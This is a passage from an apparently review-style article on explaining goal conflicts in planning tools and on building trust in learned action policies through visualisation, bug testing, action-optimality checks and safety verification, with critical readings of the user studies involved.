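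The researchers gave 30 people the original tool, 30 a version with the chart and 30 a version without plans. Everyone did Transport, Parent's Afternoon and Rovers in one sitting, with 20 minutes for each. In all three groups, they excluded a person's results for any task the person asked fewer than two questions about. This is fairer than the earlier filter, which applied to only one side of the comparison.

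Neither the chart nor the version without plans brought a consistent advantage. People rated one of the answers as more helpful with the chart, but their scores were no better. The only significant difference in scores favoured the original tool over the version without plans. The paper's statistics place this difference in Parent's Afternoon from 12 minutes onwards, but its discussion places it in Transport.

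Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage when people can see the conflicts, but their data don't support so strong a claim. With at most 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The one difference it found is evidence against their conclusion, although it may be due to chance, since they made many comparisons.

Plans might help because they sometimes achieve goals that the user didn't tick, which a user without plans has to discover by asking. Schmalz and colleagues note that the algorithms that find the conflicts also find the largest achievable sets of goals, so a future version could suggest extra goals without running a planner each time.

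### Asking in ordinary language

Eifler has worked with Guilhem Fouilhé in Toulouse on a successor to the tool. *IPEXCO* (2025) offers users a choice between ready-made questions and a chat with a language model. The language model translates the user's question into a formal query, a conventional algorithm computes the conflicts, and the language model puts the result into words.

In their sample conversation, the user asks for the conflicts in an impossible plan and gets three, the longest with five goals. The user then asks whether any goal appears in all three. The model's answer is that the delivery of grandma's groceries does, and that dropping it would make the rest possible. This is correct, because removing any one goal from a conflict resolves it. With only the list, the user would have had to find the common goal by eye.

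In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues expanded the range of questions users can ask after interviewing future users at a manufacturing company. Users can still ask why a plan misses a goal, but they can now also ask what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether they can achieve it without giving anything up, and how to achieve it. For "how" questions, the program computes the smallest sets of other goals the user could drop to make the goal possible. If cooking dinner conflicts with a child's sports match, a parent who asks how to find time to cook learns that they would have to skip the match.

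They tested the chat on 131 lay users. The task had 19 goals and 224 conflicts, and participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination of goals. The 66 people with the chat averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27. The 65 who chose from ready-made questions and got standard answers averaged 20.5, so the chat did not significantly raise scores. However, people rated it significantly more helpful.

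Chat users asked 11 questions on average, compared with 23 in the other group, but those 11 led to about 42 queries because a single message such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" could trigger a separate query for every remaining goal. Lay users in a pilot had struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions to the chat. These accounted for 62% of the questions people asked.

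Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher, while the other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit from engaging with the chat, but more capable or motivated people may simply ask more questions.

A language model can also introduce mistakes into an algorithm's correct answer. The researchers checked 100 of the users' questions by hand and found that the model, GPT-4.1 mini, had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure how often its summaries of the conflicts were accurate.

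## How does Hoffmann link explanation to trust in learned action policies?

In fast-changing environments, a program may not have time to work out a plan, so researchers often train a neural network as an action policy instead. Because most of the computation happens during training, the network can pick each action quickly.

Suppose such a network steers the delivery van. At the clinic, with 7 units of fuel left, it outputs "drive to the bakery". The dispatcher has no plan to inspect and gets no reason for the choice. The bakery and the school still conflict, but that is a fact about the task and would hold even if the choice were accidental. There is also no guarantee that the next action will be sensible. Vinzent (2026) calls neural policies "fundamentally opaque" in the outline of a seminar that Hoffmann supervises with Daniel Höller.

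The usual tools for explaining neural networks help only partly, because many were designed for single decisions, such as classifying a picture. Feature attribution, for example, measures how much each part of the input influenced the output. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues pointed out that attribution may show which features led a policy to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term goal or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For the van, attribution might single out the fuel level and the bakery's parcel, but the dispatcher still wouldn't learn that the van will have 3 units left at the bakery, too few to reach the school. Baier and colleagues ran no experiment, but this limitation follows from the method itself, which relates one input to one output.

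### Several routes to trust

Hoffmann treats explanation as one of several ways to earn trust in a policy. In *Lecture today (July 21)*, a notice to students, Hoffmann (2022) asked about a network that has learned to choose actions, "how can we gain trust in these decisions?" His group was working on explanation, safety verification, failure testing and visualisation.

A project at Perspicuous Computing, a research centre that has funded much of this work, adds two more methods. Its undated project page, *C6*, describes safeguards that try to keep a policy out of unsafe situations at run time, and retraining that uses what the other methods find. All the methods rely on an explicit model or a simulator of the environment. Hoffmann and Magazzeni had valued explicit models as a basis for explanation, but here the network chooses the actions and the model is used to check them.

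The research page of Hoffmann's FAI Group, also undated, lists policy analysis and the explanation of plans as separate examples of "Trusted AI". The page carries a notice that it is not updated regularly, so it may not reflect current priorities. The 2026 seminar has sixteen topics on verifying, testing and repairing learned models, and none on explanation or visualisation. This is weak evidence that Hoffmann has changed his mind, especially as he co-authored the 2026 study of the goal-conflict tool.

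Neither the lecture notice nor the project page ranks these methods, although they achieve different things. A user can feel confident in a policy, understand how it behaves, or have evidence that it deserves trust, and each is possible without the others. For example, a dispatcher can feel confident because the van has so far avoided problems by luck, or can understand how a bad policy fails.

### Confidence in a familiar planner

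In 2019, Hoffmann and Magazzeni discussed a service that builds explanations with the user's own planner, and wrote that this "increases the user confidence in the explanations provided". Neither they nor Cashmore and colleagues, who had designed the service, gave data to support the claim.

The claim is plausible but narrow, because it concerns confidence in the explanation, not in the plan. A user who trusts the planner has less reason to suspect that a worse planner produced the alternative plan. But a planner that often fails to find good plans will also fail to find good alternatives, and the comparison will look convincing anyway. The service's check against the original model catches plans that wouldn't work, but not mediocre plans or errors in the model. The argument doesn't carry over to a learned policy, because it relies on trust that the user doesn't have in the policy.

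The user studies of plan explanations described earlier measured scores, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness, but not trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study of planners built on language models, measured trust as the willingness to rely on an automated system. Letting the model refine its plan showed potential to raise trust without making people more accurate at evaluating plans. The same model produced both the original and refined plans, so people may trust a planner more even when it plans no better.

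### Watching a policy drive

Visualisation is meant to improve understanding. Hoffmann and colleagues in Saarbrücken and Dresden developed it on Racetrack, a standard test problem in which a car on a grid must drive from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. The policy chooses how to accelerate, and random disturbances can push the car off course.

Their 2020 tool, described on Perspicuous Computing's project page *TraceVis*, starts from recorded runs. The researchers ran the policy from every combination of starting position and velocity until the car reached the goal or crashed. The analyst sees the track in three dimensions. The height and colour of each square show how likely a car starting there is to crash, and blocks along the walls show where the crashes happen. The analyst can also look at the runs themselves, grouped by outcome or route.

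In 2022, Groß, Klauck and colleagues wrote in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* that such tools are meant to help domain experts decide whether to trust a learned policy. Both tools were made for a car alone on the track, where its position and velocity fully describe its situation. Adding other cars multiplies the number of possible situations.

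In 2025, Gros, Groß and colleagues, in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, added traffic and patches of ice, sand and broken road. A navigation program chooses the streets, and the learned policy has to avoid accidents. The tool again takes a set of recorded runs and calculates, for each moment, how many steps remain before a collision if neither car changes its velocity. Zero steps means a crash, and one to three count as a near-crash.

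The analyst sees a map with a circle at each position where such situations occurred. Each circle has four rings, one for each number of steps from zero to three, and the colour of a ring shows how many situations it contains. Clicking on a circle brings up the individual situations, which the analyst can filter by features such as the car's speed or its distance from the wall. A detailed view of each run shows the car's velocity, the action the policy chose, and the car's intended and actual positions, so the analyst can see whether a crash resulted from a bad decision or a patch of ice. The tool does not use the network's internals, so it works for any kind of policy.

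Gros and colleagues tested the tool on 68 students, half of whom got a simpler version that showed the runs without the overview, the velocities or the highlighted near-crashes. In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for example by deciding whether an accident was avoidable, or whether the policy's action or luck had saved the car. The group with the full tool did better on five of the six situations with reported results, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The categories may also be hard to apply, since Gros and colleagues classify one of their examples as "unavoidable accident" in one place and "accident caused by noise" in another.

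In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find a situation of each type themselves and explain why it fit that type. The group with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers, and about 90% of its correct answers came with a correct explanation, 22% better than the other group. These differences were significant at the 99% level.

This is reasonable evidence that the tool helps people find and explain dangerous situations. Part of the advantage is built in, though, because the tool highlights near-crashes and the task was partly to find them. The correct explanations are stronger evidence, although Gros and colleagues don't say whether the two experts who graded the answers knew which group each came from. The tool is intended for experts who must approve a policy or identify its faults, but the researchers didn't ask participants to make that judgement or to say how far they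 trusted the policy.

The map also covers only what happened in the recorded runs. A junction without circles may be safe, or the car may rarely have driven there.

### When a failure counts as a bug

Testing provides evidence about the policy itself, whatever the user thinks of it. Counting a policy's failures across many situations can mislead, because some failures are unavoidable. Suppose the van is at the clinic and still has to deliver the bakery's parcel, which takes 4 units of fuel. With 3 units left, it will fail whatever the policy does, but with 4 it can succeed, so a policy that goes to the post office first has made a mistake.

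In 2022, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues built this distinction into their definition of a bug in *Debugging a Policy*. A state s is a bug in policy π if V^π(s), the result π achieves from s, differs from V\*(s), the best result any policy could achieve from s. The result can be the cost of reaching the goal, or whether the policy reaches it.

A bug is therefore a situation from which something goes wrong later, though the policy's next action may be good. Steinmetz and colleagues considered looking for bad actions instead, but found that a policy can fail without taking any. If cost doesn't matter and the van can reach its goal from either of two places, driving from one to the other does no harm. But a policy that always drives to the other place will shuttle between them forever and never reach the goal.

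The definition of a bug resembles the question "Why A rather than B?" in that both judge a choice against an alternative. A user who asks a contrastive question names the alternative and wants reasons, whereas in a bug test a program searches for any alternative that does better. Hoffmann and Magazzeni's objection to relying on a single alternative plan doesn't apply here, because one better run proves that the policy fell short. Ruling out a suspected bug is harder, because it requires showing that no alternative does better.

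Confirming a bug can be as hard as planning, and people tend to use learned policies where planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use shortcuts that recognise only some bugs. One tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue. If this reaches a goal that the policy would otherwise miss, the original state is a bug. Planners widely use optimistic estimates of the distance to a goal, but these don't help on their own. If a policy needs 9 units to reach the goal and an estimate shows that at least 5 are necessary, the best possible result might still be 9.

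The program finds test situations by taking short random walks from states it already has, favouring actions after which the policy needs many steps to reach the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies in ten families of planning problems. In one of these families, Scanalyzer, the policy had solved all 50 standard tasks, but it missed a reachable goal in an average of 28.5% of the generated situations. Without the bias towards difficult situations, the figure was 4%. In two other families, the tests found no such failures. A meaningful test took hours, partly because these networks were slow to evaluate.

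The Scanalyzer result shows that a perfect score on standard tasks may reveal little about a policy. The program deliberately searched for failures, so the percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Steinmetz and colleagues hope that extensive testing can eventually certify a policy, but a test without failures covers only the situations tested.

A follow-up paper, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), automates a check that needs less computation and compares the policy's behaviour in an easier and a harder situation. If the van delivers a parcel with 8 units of fuel but fails with 10, the failure must be a bug, because the route that worked with 8 units would still work. The FAI Group's publication list also includes a 2025 paper on using such tests during training.

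### Checking a single action

A bug test doesn't identify the decision that caused the problem. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, October 2025) presents a way to check whether a given action starts a lowest-cost plan. If a policy reaches the goal at too high a cost, running this check along its path shows where it first went wrong.

Let h\*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state s, and let s′ be the state after action a. The action is optimal exactly when h\*(s) = cost(a) + h\*(s′). Suppose the van is at the clinic and must serve both the post office and the bakery. Going to the post office first costs 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 units. Driving to the bakery first costs 4 units, plus 5 for the trip back through the clinic to the post office, so it is not optimal at a total of 9.

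The simplest method runs a separate search for each side of the equation, but Eisenhut and colleagues combine the two. Their program searches for an optimal plan from s and tags every state whose best route found so far begins with the action being tested. When two states look equally good, it explores the tagged one first. The action is optimal if the first goal state the program selects to explore has a tag. The program can stop sooner if all the states still waiting to be explored have tags, or if none of them do.

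Eisenhut and colleagues took 1,589 planning tasks and randomly selected two possible opening actions in each, which gave 3,178 problems. With 30 minutes per problem, the single search solved 1,616 to 1,648 of them, depending on the heuristic, while two searches in sequence solved 1,507 to 1,559. Checking one action is in theory as hard as planning, but in practice it was often faster than finding an optimal plan because the program could stop early.

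About half the problems remained unsolved, and people most need a learned policy for large tasks. Eisenhut and colleagues suggest checking a policy's decisions on smaller tasks instead, but the results may not carry over. Their experiments also used random actions rather than a trained policy's decisions, so they measure how fast the check runs, not how many mistakes it would find.

Eisenhut and colleagues suggest that the check could also answer questions like the one Krarup and colleagues studied, "Why is action b used in state s, rather than action a?" If both actions are optimal, the planner's choice between them was arbitrary. If a is not optimal, the user learns that it is worse, but not by how much or what would be lost by choosing it. A fuller explanation would need more computation, because the program often saves time by stopping before it has worked out the cost.

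### What a safety proof guarantees

Safety verification checks whether a policy can reach an unsafe state from any of a given set of start states, which testing can't settle. Vinzent and Hoffmann presented a method for this in their 2021 slides, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. The method groups states that share certain features and checks which groups the policy could move between. This simplified picture includes every move the policy can make, and possibly some that it can't. If it contains no path from a start state to an unsafe state, the model contains none either.

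A successful proof covers every start state in the set, including those nobody has tried. An explanation of one decision gives no such assurance about the next. An answer about goal conflicts doesn't either, because it describes the task rather than the policy.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is and what the user has defined as unsafe. It also doesn't show that the policy achieves its goal, since a van that never leaves the depot would pass. After experiments on Racetrack, Vinzent and Hoffmann concluded only that such verification "may be feasible". The running time depended heavily on how finely they grouped the states.
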